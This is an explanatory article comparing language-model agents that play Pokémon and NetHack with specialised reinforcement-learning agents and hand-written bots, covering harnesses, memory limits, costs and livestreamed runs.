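# Language-model agents playing video games, and why they have trailed specialised players

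## What is being compared, and why game play is taken as evidence

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting what comes next. Developers connect these models to tools, so that the text a model writes can run a command or edit a file, and models connected this way now write software and prove theorems. They also play video games, but for years they played worse than small neural networks trained on a single game and hand-written bots, and sometimes worse than children. In early 2025 the essay *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* rated Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet below a six-year-old.

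Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from the same company, showed an odd mismatch between its software skills and its game play. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 320 minutes. The uncertainty is wide, from 170 to 729 minutes, but even the low end is nearly three hours of expert work. Yet the same model spent weeks inside one office building in *Pokémon Red*, a children's game from 1996. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a retrospective on the run and its successors, reports that the building took just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for everything before it.

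Newer models have since closed much of the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, and in June Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that Fable 5 had completed *FireRed*, a remake of the same game, from screenshots alone. The puzzle is therefore largely historical, though people still disagree about what it implied. It can be called the *reverse transfer gap*, meaning that general competence in language and code failed to carry over to games that specialised systems play well. The gap is "reverse" because programs that could only play one game were already common, whereas language models acquired difficult professional skills first.

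### One turn of the loop

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it reads the state of a task, chooses an action and sees the result. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by the blogger qingze, documents a single turn in unusual detail. The turn comes from a July 2026 run in which Fable 5 played a Chinese translation of FireRed.

At the start of each turn, a program of about 800 lines copies the game's screen, doubles its size, and sends it to the model as an observation, with the model's own notes and a fixed question about what to do next. The model reasons in writing about the screen and its plan, then ends its reply with an action, which is a list of one to five presses chosen from the eight Game Boy buttons, or an empty list to wait. The program passes these presses to an emulator (software that imitates the Game Boy), waits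 until the picture stops moving, and takes another screenshot. This screenshot is the result of the turn and the observation for the next one. Fable 5 needed 1,785 turns, costing $65.40, to win the first of the game's eight badges.

In *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a suite of six games for testing language models, the model reads a text description of its surroundings, such as a wall five steps ahead, and replies with the name of an action. Each model receives the rules and a list of allowed actions at the start. If it names an action that does not exist, the software reports the error and makes a default move instead. The models were not trained specifically on these games and saw no worked examples, a condition researchers call zero-shot.

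Each turn of the loop counts as one step, but the amount of play in a step varies widely, so step counts are hard to interpret without knowing what the software allowed in each step. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes the model writing a paragraph of text before every button press during the 2025 livestream of Claude playing Pokémon. In qingze's run, Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per call. The developer of the livestream let Opus 4.7 queue longer sequences than earlier models could, and one viewer suspected that it would show slower progress than Opus 4.6 if button presses were counted instead of steps. Nobody seems to have done that count.

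### The harness and the context window

That software, called the harness, is everything around the model that supplies its observations, tools, notes and allowed actions. Qingze's was deliberately minimal. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) outlined the original setup for Pokémon Red, which gave the model a basic memory, the screen's pixels, and functions for pressing buttons and navigating. Other builders have added much more. Some harnesses copy the player's exact coordinates from the emulator's memory, find routes, draw a map as the agent explores, or use another copy of the model as a critic.

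Every layer of this kind compensates for a known weakness in the model. Builders read coordinates from the game's memory, for example, because models could not reliably tell floor from wall by looking. But with this help, a good score partly reflects the engineer's work, and the help is easy to miss. When qingze examined nine open-source harnesses for Pokémon, several of them advertised as relying on vision, only one gave the model only screenshots.

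Even a minimal harness needs some way to keep a record of the past, because a model's weights, its internal settings, do not change while it plays. The model can use what it has found out during a game only if that information is in the text it receives. The context window limits how much text the model can take into account at once. In qingze's run, a typical turn added about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one, and images use tokens too). At that rate, two thousand turns would add up to roughly two million tokens, and the run covered only the opening stretch of the game. Extrapolating from it, qingze estimated that a complete playthrough of Pokémon would take tens of thousands of turns, and so tens of millions of tokens.

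An agent has to drop some of its history to stay within its context window. Anthropic tells developers they can replace a long history with a summary, delete old tool results that the agent could fetch again, or let the agent write notes to storage outside the window. Qingze's harness combined a summary with notes. After every 20 turns, the model summarised where it was and what it was trying to do, and the harness deleted the old messages and images. The harness kept the notes and showed them to the model on every turn. BALROG's standard setting is cruder and shows the model only its last 16 observations, which is less than 0.2% of a 10,000-turn game.

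*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, an essay of December 2025, compares the model's situation to that of a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on written reminders. The comparison is good, within limits, and it explains why a false note can do more damage than a missing one. In an early test of qingze's harness, a small model wrote down that movement failed in every direction, then relied on that note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run.

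### How a specialised agent differs

A specialised agent is a system built for one game or a small family of games. Some are bots whose rules of play a programmer wrote by hand. Trained agents usually come from reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. A neural network receives the state of the game, *s*, and assigns a probability to each possible action, *a*; this mapping, written π(*a* | *s*), is the agent's policy. The game returns a number, the reward, when something desirable happens, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of the sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely, and the agent plays again, perhaps millions of times. Long games are hard for this method too, because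 discounting leaves distant rewards with little value. With γ at 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and one 10,000 steps away keeps less than 0.01 per cent, so designers often add smaller rewards along the route.

An RL agent stores what it learns in its weights, so it doesn't need notes to remember how its game works, but it can be useless at everything else. Comparing it with a language model is uneven in both directions. The RL agent has had enormous practice at the game but hasn't learned from any text about it. The language model's training data includes walkthroughs, but the model usually gets few attempts at the game, and none of them changes its weights.

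### Pokémon and NetHack

*Pokémon Red* and the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue* are role-playing games. The player walks across a map of square tiles, catches creatures and fights turn-based battles with them, collects eight badges from "gym leaders", and finishes by defeating a final series of opponents and then the champion. Between battles, the player must get past many obstacles: mazes, floor tiles that spin the player across a room, locked doors, boulders that must be pushed onto switches, and trees that block the way until one of the creatures learns to cut them down. A child might take 20 to 40 hours to finish the game. For *FireRed*, qingze gives a figure of about 25 hours.

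Mistakes in the game seldom do worse than waste time. A player who loses a battle gives up half their money and wakes at the last healing station, with the team and its experience intact. On its first visit to an area called the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 left behind an item that it would need much later to push boulders. According to *Claude Plays Pokémon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, the model eventually recognised that it had to go back, and then fetched the item quickly. The same essay credits the run's progress mostly to persistence, because Opus 4.5 kept trying for weeks at points where a human with its weaknesses would have quit.

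*NetHack* punishes that style of play. It is a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters, in which the player must descend through more than 50 levels, take an amulet and carry it back out. When the character dies, the game deletes the saved file, and the player starts from nothing in a newly generated dungeon. Paglieri and colleagues estimate that a full game takes between 10,000 and 100,000 turns and that a person needs years to master it.

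The two games test different things. In Pokémon, an agent does better if it remembers what it has tried and notices when it is going in circles. In NetHack, it must also stay alive, because one careless action can erase thousands of turns of progress. The games also differ in how much a model can know beforehand. The map of Pokémon Red is the same for everyone, and fans have documented it in detail. In the FireRed run, Fable 5 wrote the name of an errand item, Oak's Parcel, in its notes 141 turns before it appeared in the game. General advice about NetHack is also plentiful online, but no guide can give the dungeon's layout, because each new game generates a different one.

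### The argument under test

People care about these games partly because of a larger argument, about whether general-purpose AI systems could act dangerously on their own. It turns on long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a goal consistently over thousands of steps, remembering what was learned and correcting errors. In outline:

1. An AI system that is dangerous through its own autonomous action must be able to pursue goals coherently over long stretches.
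2. Games measure this ability, and do so cheaply.
3. General language models do badly at games that specialised agents play well.
4. Therefore general language models lack the ability, and with it the capacity for dangerous autonomy.

Analysis of how an AI system might cause harm, and how long a chain of actions that would take, bears on the opening premise, as does the record of what agents have done outside games. No game score can establish it. METR does treat the subjects as connected, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* it gives priority to measurements that help to assess risks from autonomy. But its time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human expert, not how long an AI system can act unaided.

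The claim that games are cheap is easier to check. Paglieri and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the usual tests of agents involved a few dozen rounds of interaction at most, whereas a game simulator can run thousands of rounds on modest hardware and score them automatically. Long tests of professional work are expensive to build. In METR's January 2026 suite, only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more had a completion time measured from actual humans. Pokémon is a partial exception, since qingze paid $73.50 for 2,000 turns and expected a complete run to cost low four figures.

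The harder part of that premise is whether games measure *coherence*. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand people. A long task, for METR, is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Some stretches of a game fit that description, but others are a series of separate tasks. A low score may also have nothing to do with whether an agent keeps to its goal. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, said in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's difficulties begin with understanding what the pixels mean. An agent that mistakes a door for a wall may still be keeping to its goal. Transcripts of the reasoning help to tell these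 failures apart, as do experiments that keep the model fixed and change only its tools or its memory.

The relevant evidence for the claim that general models trail specialists is comparative: the records of specialised agents, test suites that put every model through the same harness, and matches in which both kinds of player meet under the same rules. Livestreams are weaker evidence because their developers alter the harness between models and rarely repeat a run. The strength of the specialists varies from game to game. Paglieri and colleagues noted that even networks trained on billions of examples from NetHack had made very limited progress in the game by 2024.

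Training experiments help test the last step, the inference from poor play to a missing ability. If a modest amount of practice on games removes the deficit, the model may have lacked experience with that kind of task rather than a general ability to pursue goals. Anthropic made the corresponding inference from success when Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in February 2025, presenting the result as a sign that the model could stay focused on open-ended goals and would be useful to people building agents. Anyone who accepts the badges as evidence of focus must also count weeks spent in one building as evidence against it.

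## What specialised game players have achieved, and at what cost

Specialised agents play some of these games well, though fewer than people tend to assume. One small network has learned to finish Pokémon Red, with considerable help from its designers. In NetHack, the strongest specialists are handwritten programs, and trained networks have made little progress. Both results took far more practice or programming than a language model usually gets.

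### The network that finished Pokémon Red

In February 2025 David Rubinstein and several collaborators completed Pokémon Red with a network of about five million parameters. *RL Algorithm and Policy*, one chapter of the project's write-up, gives the network's size as 20 megabytes, five orders of magnitude smaller than the language model DeepSeek. The team trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that changes the policy in small, bounded steps. In *Show HN* (2025), the forum thread that announced the result, one contributor who had tested random button presses reported that the player character never left the starting town, even after billions of steps.

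At each step the network receives the screen in greyscale at half resolution, details of the player's team and bag, about 2,000 flags from the game's memory that record which events have already happened, and a mask showing which tiles on the screen it has not yet visited. *Observations* reports that the developers' rule was to supply nothing that a human player could not find out. A human would have to remember this information, though, and without the mask the agent tended to return to places it had already visited. The network's own memory reaches back about 1,000 steps at best. The specialised player therefore had a harness too, and in one respect it was better than a language model's notes, because the game's event flags are always correct.

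*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) gives exact reward figures for a closely related agent. The paper shares authors with Rubinstein's project and covers roughly the first fifth of the game. The agent earned 2 points for each completed event, 0.005 for each map tile that was new in that playthrough, and 2.5 times the fraction of health restored, summed over the team. It also earned a reward for raising its creatures' levels, at a quarter of the rate once the levels added up to more than 22. When the researchers removed the exploration reward, the agent stayed close to home and reached no milestones. When they multiplied it by ten, the agent did almost nothing but explore and rarely beat the first gym leader.

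The healing reward also had an unintended effect. Restoring one creature from empty to full health earned 2.5 points, more than a story event did. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, which can drain health from an opponent, learned to fight cave bats that drained it back, making the battles almost endless. These agents averaged 399 heals per game, compared with 23 for human players, and none reached the next city.

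When the agent could pick its own first creature, it consistently chose Charmander, a poor choice against the first gym leader, because the other two needed one or two more button presses to reach. It made this mistake because its discount factor, γ = 0.997, gave it an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333 steps, and the gym leader was thousands of steps away.

Without further help, RL did not get far. The standard version of the agent reached the second gym's city in 85% of games, but took about 25,300 steps to get there, while skilled humans averaged 11,200. It beat that gym's leader in 27% of games. No version reached the third gym, which is blocked by a tree that the player must learn to cut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, got ahead of this specialist that same month by winning its third badge, which Pleines and colleagues singled out as noteworthy.

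Rubinstein's team got through the rest of the game partly by changing the task. According to *The Environment*, play began after an early errand, with a starting creature that could learn to cut trees. The software supplied unlimited money and threw away surplus items when the bag was full. It taught the creatures two skills that the story requires, surfing and pushing boulders, and solved the boulder puzzles itself. The team also used scripts for cutting trees during development but later removed them.

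The developers also added rewards for reaching particular areas, because agents rewarded only for exploring wandered the map and never concentrated on an essential hideout. These rewards built knowledge of the plot into the training. The developers call them their "least favorite addition" in *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, but they saw no way to do without them while the agent could not read the game's text. The network had won with each script turned off individually, but the developers did not yet have a stable winning run with all the scripts off.

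*The Swarm* also describes a change to the training itself. Whenever one copy of the game completed a required objective, every other copy loaded that copy's saved state and continued from there. Before this, copies scattered across the map had produced data too varied for the network to learn from, which held the project up for months. The change also meant that a winning run could combine the progress of several copies, since at each stage they all continued from whichever had succeeded first. The developers acknowledged that the agent might generalise less well as a result.

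Training took between seven hours and a week. The write-up gives no total number of steps, but *Actually Coding the RL System* reports a peak speed of 10,000 steps a second, so a seven-hour run had at most about 250 million steps. Each step lasts about 24 frames, or 0.4 seconds of game time, so the run covered at most roughly three years of continuous play, in a game that takes a new player about 25 hours to finish. The seven-hour run came only after more than a month of tuning the training settings.

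All this practice did not make the agent good at battles. *Pokémon Battling* explains that the team didn't try to teach them, since an agent that keeps gaining levels and retrying will almost always win in the end. Other agents specialise in competitive battling. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on reconstructed human matches. The method has not become routine, either. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes agents that still fall into loops or open menus over and over, and the system it presents is designed only to leave the house, reach the tall grass and win the first battle.

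### NetHack's hand-written bots

A bot first won a full game of NetHack on 25 January 2015, according to NetHackWiki's *Bot*. It was built on BotHack, a hand-written framework. krajj7's *BotHack* notes that the framework needs no changes to the game, so its bots can play on the same public servers as people. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) seem to have missed this win, writing in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that to the best of their knowledge only humans had ever beaten the game.

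Differences between versions of NetHack may account for some of this disagreement. In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) observed that earlier bots had often exploited weaknesses that the game's developers later removed. They knew of no bot that had won version 3.6.6, the one researchers use. BotHack relied at least partly on "pudding farming", a trick for generating an endless supply of items. Even so, it won a complete game without any training, and no trained network is known to have won one.

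The challenge that Hambro and colleagues organised set hand-written bots against neural networks and drew 631 submissions over 144 days. In the final phase, each submission played 4,096 games with a rotating set of characters, some much weaker than others. The organisers ranked submissions by games won and then by median score, but no submission won a game. Hand-written bots took the top three places, and the best of them had nearly three times the median score of the best neural entry. That entry, RAPH, used a trained network for fighting and hand-written routines for most other things. Another team, Kakao Brain, trained networks from scratch for 10 billion steps each and still finished outside the top three.

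The winner, AutoAscend, keeps a record of every level it has seen and switches between routines that its authors call strategies. An exploration routine gives way to combat when a monster appears, and combat gives way to emergency healing. In a fight, the program scores 34 possible actions and takes the best. Its rules for food are simple:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none, eat stored rations when hungry.
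3. As a last resort, pray when fainting, but never within 500 turns of the previous prayer.

*Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) summarises the overall plan as staying on the first level until the character reaches experience level 8, then descending quickly. Hambro and colleagues thought hand-written bots did well because programmers could write down such strategies directly. A network has to discover them from sparse rewards, and it was unclear how to give it the advice that human players read.

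AutoAscend was a poor player by human standards. Its median score was 5,300 points, not far above the beginner range, which ends at 2,000, while human games that end in victory average 6.98 million. It did much better with strong characters, and one in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000. Score is an imperfect measure of progress, however. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that expert players can win while keeping their scores low. Some teams collected points without advancing by keeping their characters on the safer top level, where they often ran out of food.

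### Trained networks in NetHack since 2021

One way to improve the networks was to train them to copy the bot. Researchers recorded 100,000 of AutoAscend's games, containing more than three billion moves. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) found that a network's results in the game improved smoothly as it got better at predicting the bot's moves. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) also gave networks access to the hierarchy of strategies that AutoAscend's designers had chosen. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) identified a difficulty with adding practice to imitation, which is that a network can forget skills it has copied while learning others through RL. *Syllabus* (November 2024) still placed online RL behind both hand-written bots and imitation.

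Recent work has trained agents for much longer. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks. The agent has one policy rewarded for scoring points, another rewarded for regaining health, and a controller that decides which policy acts and for how long. It clearly outscored agents without this division and was still improving when training stopped. Adding rewards created with a language model's help raised the score further.

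Matthews and colleagues extended the method in 2026. Their controller mixes rewards for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, improving armour, eating, and gaining experience. After 40 billion steps, theirs was the only agent in the comparison that regularly visited both the Gnomish Mines, which branch off between levels 2 and 4, and the Oracle, who appears between levels 5 and 9. It found the entrance to Sokoban, a puzzle area just below the Oracle, about twice as often as the next best agent. These gains are all in the early part of a game with more than 50 levels.

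Matthews and colleagues attributed the improvement in agents built this way to better exploration. To test whether the gain came from the controller planning further ahead, they varied its discount factor, which had little effect on the results. The best trained agent in NetHack therefore offers little evidence of long-range planning, even though the game seems to demand it.

It is hard to say whether these agents have overtaken AutoAscend. Henaff and colleagues mainly trained the Monk, one of the easier characters, while the 2021 challenge rotated through all of them. Matthews and colleagues rewarded and measured how much of the map the agent revealed, because an agent can raise its score forever by killing weak monsters on the first level.

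### Crafter

RL has done better in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft and one of the games in BALROG. The player sees a small patch of a randomly generated world and chooses among 17 actions to gather materials, make tools and stay alive. The agent earns 1 point for unlocking each of 22 achievements, which range from making basic tools to finding a diamond. It also loses 0.1 for each point of health lost and gains 0.1 for each point regained. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) gives the standard training budget as one million frames, a small fraction of the practice used in NetHack.

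Within that budget, an agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) obtained a reward of 67.42% and a score of 27.91% in a fast near-copy of the game. The previous bests were 53.20% and 19.4%. The score is lower than the reward because it is a geometric mean of the success rates on all 22 achievements (*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, 2025), so rare achievements pull it down sharply. An agent that always unlocked 15 achievements, and unlocked each of the other seven in 1% of games, would have an average success rate of 68.5% but a score in the twenties. The best agents are probably similar, reliable on most achievements and weak on the hardest.

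These agents also practise more than a million frames would suggest, because they learn a model of how the game behaves and then train inside it. Researchers call this training in imagination. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) let agents train for up to 10 million real frames, with a 64 to 1 ratio of imagined to real data.

### How the practice compares

| Game | Specialist | Prior help | Practice | Result |
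|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Red | Rubinstein's network | Later start, scripts, unlimited money, rewards for key areas | 7 hours to a week; at most about 250 million steps in the shortest runs | Finished the game in 2025 |
| Pokémon Red, first fifth | Network of Pleines and colleagues | Later start, rewards for events, exploration, healing and levels | About 36 hours | Reached the second gym's city in 85% of games |
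| NetHack, older version | Bot based on BotHack | Hand-written rules | None | Won a full game in 2015 |
| NetHack 3.6.6 | AutoAscend | Hand-written rules | None | Median score of 5,300 in 2021, no wins |
| NetHack | Network of Matthews and colleagues | Five hand-chosen rewards | 40 billion steps | Regularly reached landmarks in the first nine levels, no wins |
| Crafter (near-copy) | Agent in *Improving Transformer World Models* | Reward for each achievement | 1 million real steps, plus imagined ones | Reward 67.42%, score 27.91% |

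The Pokémon network had trained on the same map for the equivalent of years before it won. Giving a language model the same amount of practice, 250 million button presses, would cost about $2.8 million at the price qingze paid for Fable 5, with an average of 3.3 presses per turn.

The language model has the advantage in written knowledge. *The Environment* points out that a player who reads the name of a skill-teaching item knows immediately what it does. The network could not learn this from the game, so the developers wrote scripts for several such skills. A language model can read the name, and Rubinstein's team expected one could have handled much of the tree-cutting problem. They also wondered when a language model would replace their whole approach.

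The hand-written bots are closer to a language model because they too begin with knowledge and no practice. But their programmers have already turned that knowledge into instructions that run whenever the right conditions arise. AutoAscend, for example, checks its food rules automatically. A language model may have been trained on the same advice about corpses and prayer, but it must still recall that advice on the turn when the character begins to faint.

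## Language models playing Pokémon on public livestreams

The livestreams test what a language model can do with its written knowledge of a game when it has had no practice at playing. Each follows a single run while a developer watches and sometimes changes the help the model gets. A run that reaches the end shows that a model can finish the game with that much help, but it is poor evidence about which model plays better.

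### Claude and Gemini in the spring of 2025

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, built the Claude stream. *The PokéAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 actions to complete a small part of *Pokémon Red*. Even that was a big advance, since an older Claude model had failed to leave the starting location. Progress then almost stopped, and when Julian Bradshaw compared the Claude stream with a newer one for Google's Gemini in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* in April 2025, he put the run then under way at about 215,000 actions. Claude had picked up its most recent notable item, which teaches a creature to light dark caves, nearly 100,000 actions earlier.

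Claude played through a harness that laid a coordinate grid and other information over each screenshot, added facts from the emulator's memory, and supplied a starting prompt full of advice on how to approach the game. Claude could save text for later, and the software periodically summarised and cleared its history. Claude could also name a square on the visible grid, and a navigation tool would walk the character there. A second copy of the model, known to viewers as Critic Claude, occasionally reviewed the first one's play and tried to stop it going in circles. Claude still had to work out its position again after every move, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, published a year later.

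Joel Zhang, a software engineer not affiliated with Google, created the Gemini stream to see how far Gemini could get in *Pokémon Blue* with better tools. According to his page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the harness gave the main model a screenshot with a grid, data from the emulator's memory, and a text map that filled in as the character explored. After roughly every 100 actions, a summary replaced the old messages.

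Three further copies of Gemini helped it:

- A pathfinder planned routes by reasoning alone, usually by working through breadth-first search, a standard method that explores outward from the starting square one move at a time until it reaches the goal.
- A boulder strategist worked out sequences of pushes for the puzzles in Victory Road, the cave before the final battles.
- "Guidance Gemini" criticised the main model every 25 turns and suggested what to do next, in a "walkthrough" that it wrote from its own training data and that was often wrong.

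The main model decided when to call the pathfinder or the strategist. The Decoder took this as a sign that Gemini could at least distinguish routine situations from complicated ones.

People who knew both streams disagreed about whose navigation was better. Bradshaw thought Claude's tool arguably had the edge because it reliably walked to any valid square. A reader replied that it only reached squares already on the screen, so Claude still had to find its own way around walls, while Gemini's pathfinder could cross half a map that the character had already explored. The reader's point seems stronger for long games, because an agent that spends all day in a maze may forget why it went in, and crossing the maze in a turn or two avoids that problem.

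In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's Gemini Team reports that the model had trouble using the Game Boy's raw pixels during the first run, so the harness translated the necessary information into text. For one stretch of the game, Zhang removed the images altogether, and the model did about as well from the text alone.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. A second run, which began on 22 May, took 406.5 hours, the figure people often quote. During the first run, Zhang changed the harness as difficulties came up. On 14 April, for example, he added the pathfinder, which then solved a maze that had held Gemini up. He also told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the game. The second run used the finished harness from the start and had no such interventions.

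The second run took half as long, but the reason is unclear. It also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its prompt told the model to act as a player completely new to the game, which may have reduced the model's false beliefs. Zhang's rule was to fix the problem and restart if a limitation in the system left the agent hopelessly stuck, so a failed second run would have led to a third. For comparison, thousands of people typing commands at once in the crowd experiment Twitch Plays Pokémon finished *Red* in just over 16 days, or about 392 hours.

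The Gemini Team credited the agent with remarkable long-term coherence because it chose its own goals and met a long series of requirements to finish the game. The main model chose the goals, but the text map, the summaries and the guidance model helped it keep track of them, so the result shows coherence in the whole system rather than in the model alone.

In April, Gemini had made it nearly twice as far as Claude in a third as many actions, and some Google employees promoted this as a win. Zhang attributed the lead to a better harness, and an informal experiment that month supports this view. The anonymous *Research Notes* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the basic harness that Hershey had released. Bradshaw, who edited the notes, reported early impressions that Gemini was better at making a map and Claude quicker to give up a mistaken objective, but that the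 differences were fairly subtle. Without a refined harness, models from all three companies had trouble getting out of the bedroom where the game begins.

### The GPT stream and *Pokémon Crystal*

OpenAI's models played on a third stream, GPT Plays Pokémon. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that in August 2025 GPT-5 finished *Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3. The headline calls this a record time, but the figures are step counts. Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* reported that the model played slowly and could take several minutes to name a creature. GPT-5 worked from screenshots and a simplified minimap showing its position. A panel on the stream listed its next goals, items and team, though it isn't clear how much of this the model received.

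The Gemini and GPT streams then moved on to *Pokémon Crystal*, a longer game with 16 badges across two regions. By December 2025 GPT-5.1 had finished it in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, with a good minimap but fairly little other help. That was only about three times as long as a human player takes.

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less consistent. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* describes a race that Zhang set up between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model won all 16 badges and beat the hidden final opponent, while the older one had four badges. Aigazine reports that both models finished, Gemini 3 Pro after about 24,178 turns and Gemini 2.5 Pro after about 42,108. Both accounts are second-hand, and if they describe the same race, they can both be right only if Gemini 2.5 Pro kept playing long after it lost.

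Reported completion times also differ. Karten and colleagues mention a 173-hour completion by Gemini 3 Pro without naming the game, whereas people following the *Crystal* run put it at about 424.5 hours. The shorter figure may refer to another game or to an earlier finishing point in *Crystal*, which continues long after the first set of final battles. Until someone settles this, 173 hours shouldn't appear in a comparison of *Crystal* runs.

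### Claude's second year with *Pokémon Red*

Claude, meanwhile, was still playing *Red*. Four models released after 3.7 Sonnet (Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) reached the usual sticking points faster but made no real progress beyond them. Opus 4.5 got past them in late 2025.

The harness had changed in the meantime, giving the model less help in some ways and more in others. Hershey had removed many of the prompts written for particular difficulties. But the software now labelled the floor tiles that spin the player around as obstacles, and it waited for the character to stop spinning before taking a screenshot. These last two changes made it easier to get through the Team Rocket Hideout, one of the two places where earlier models had stopped. Viewers who knew the stream well still thought the hideout was far from trivial, and Opus 4.5 clearly saw better and used its notes better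 than earlier models. These improvements in the model probably account for most of its success, but no older model tried the hideout under the same conditions.

Opus 4.5 spent 50,000 steps in the office building, then about 8,000 crossing the Safari Zone and 112,000 getting through a mansion full of switches and barriers. By February 2026, after about 230,000 steps, it had all eight badges but was stuck in Victory Road. Hershey restarted the game when Opus 4.6 came out.

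Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 had needed about 200,000. Opus 4.5 spent some 162,000 of those steps in the office building and the mansion, and roughly 37,000 in the rest of the game, not much more than Opus 4.6 used in total. Opus 4.6 therefore improved mainly by avoiding two long delays. That matters a great deal in a long task, but it doesn't mean Opus 4.6 was seven times faster throughout. With one run each, it is hard to know how much of the improvement was luck.

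Opus 4.6 was stuck in Victory Road for months. Observers still disagree about whether it failed to see the switches in the boulder puzzles or saw them but didn't understand what they were for.

For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving full or partial screenshots as a visual memory. In addition to the longer button sequences, the harness now accepted repeated presses of A within one step in conversations and menus. Critic Claude and the hints about how to interpret the graphics were gone by then, and the prompt contained less general advice. The software still marked which tiles the character could walk on.

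Opus 4.7 finished *Red* in May 2026. It had first lost a close match to the last opponent, then stocked up on healing items before a later attempt. The new tools probably weren't decisive, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in and the saved screenshots helped only occasionally. The repeated button presses may have mattered more than they seem to, because random battles in the cave took fewer steps and so used less of the context window. Nobody has run Opus 4.5 or 4.6 with the new harness.

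Gemini had already finished *Blue* with a harness of about the same strength. Critics had called Zhang's original set-up too elaborate, and he gradually removed parts of it. In about March 2026 Gemini completed the game without the minimap, the ready-made pathfinder, the boulder strategist, or advance information about which tiles were walkable. It could still write its own Python scripts to find routes, which some people will count as help and others as part of what a capable agent should do for itself. The stream's own notes are almost the only record of this run, but the result removes the easiest explanation for Gemini's early success, that it was due entirely to the tools.

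### Playing from screenshots alone

The next runs removed most of the remaining help. Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even when a harness gave them extra tools, whereas Fable 5 had no maps or navigation aids in the run announced in June 2026. The company published a time-lapse video of the run but did not report its cost or the number of steps, hours or attempts. It also did not describe the memory system that a game of this length requires.

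This is a company's account of its own product, so outside evidence matters. Qingze's run covered only the opening of the game, but its conditions were at least as strict as those Anthropic described, and the emulator did not pause while the model was thinking. For comparison, qingze points to VideoGameBench, in which models play from raw screenshots in real time. The best published scores on *Crystal* in that benchmark were below 1% completion. Karten and colleagues found in late 2025 that models without a harness made almost no progress in *Pokémon Emerald*.

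In July 2026, OpenAI mentioned in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten *FireRed* with a vision-only harness, on the GPT stream. A fluke is unlikely, since two companies' models finished the same game within months of each other. All the models that finished these games are proprietary. As of March 2026, according to Karten and colleagues, no open-source model had completed a Pokémon adventure.

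| Model and game | When | Main help beyond screenshots and buttons | Furthest point | Reported length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red* | From February 2025 | Memory readouts, grid, navigator, notes, critic | Three badges | About 215,000 actions by April |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, first run | Finished 2 May 2025 | Memory readouts, text map, helper models, changes during play | Finished | 106,505 steps, 813 hours |
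| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, second run | Began 22 May 2025 | The same parts, fixed in advance | Finished | 406.5 hours |
| GPT-5, *Red* | August 2025 | Minimap | Finished | 6,470 steps |
| GPT-5.1, *Crystal* | By December 2025 | Minimap | Finished | 9,454 steps, 108 hours |
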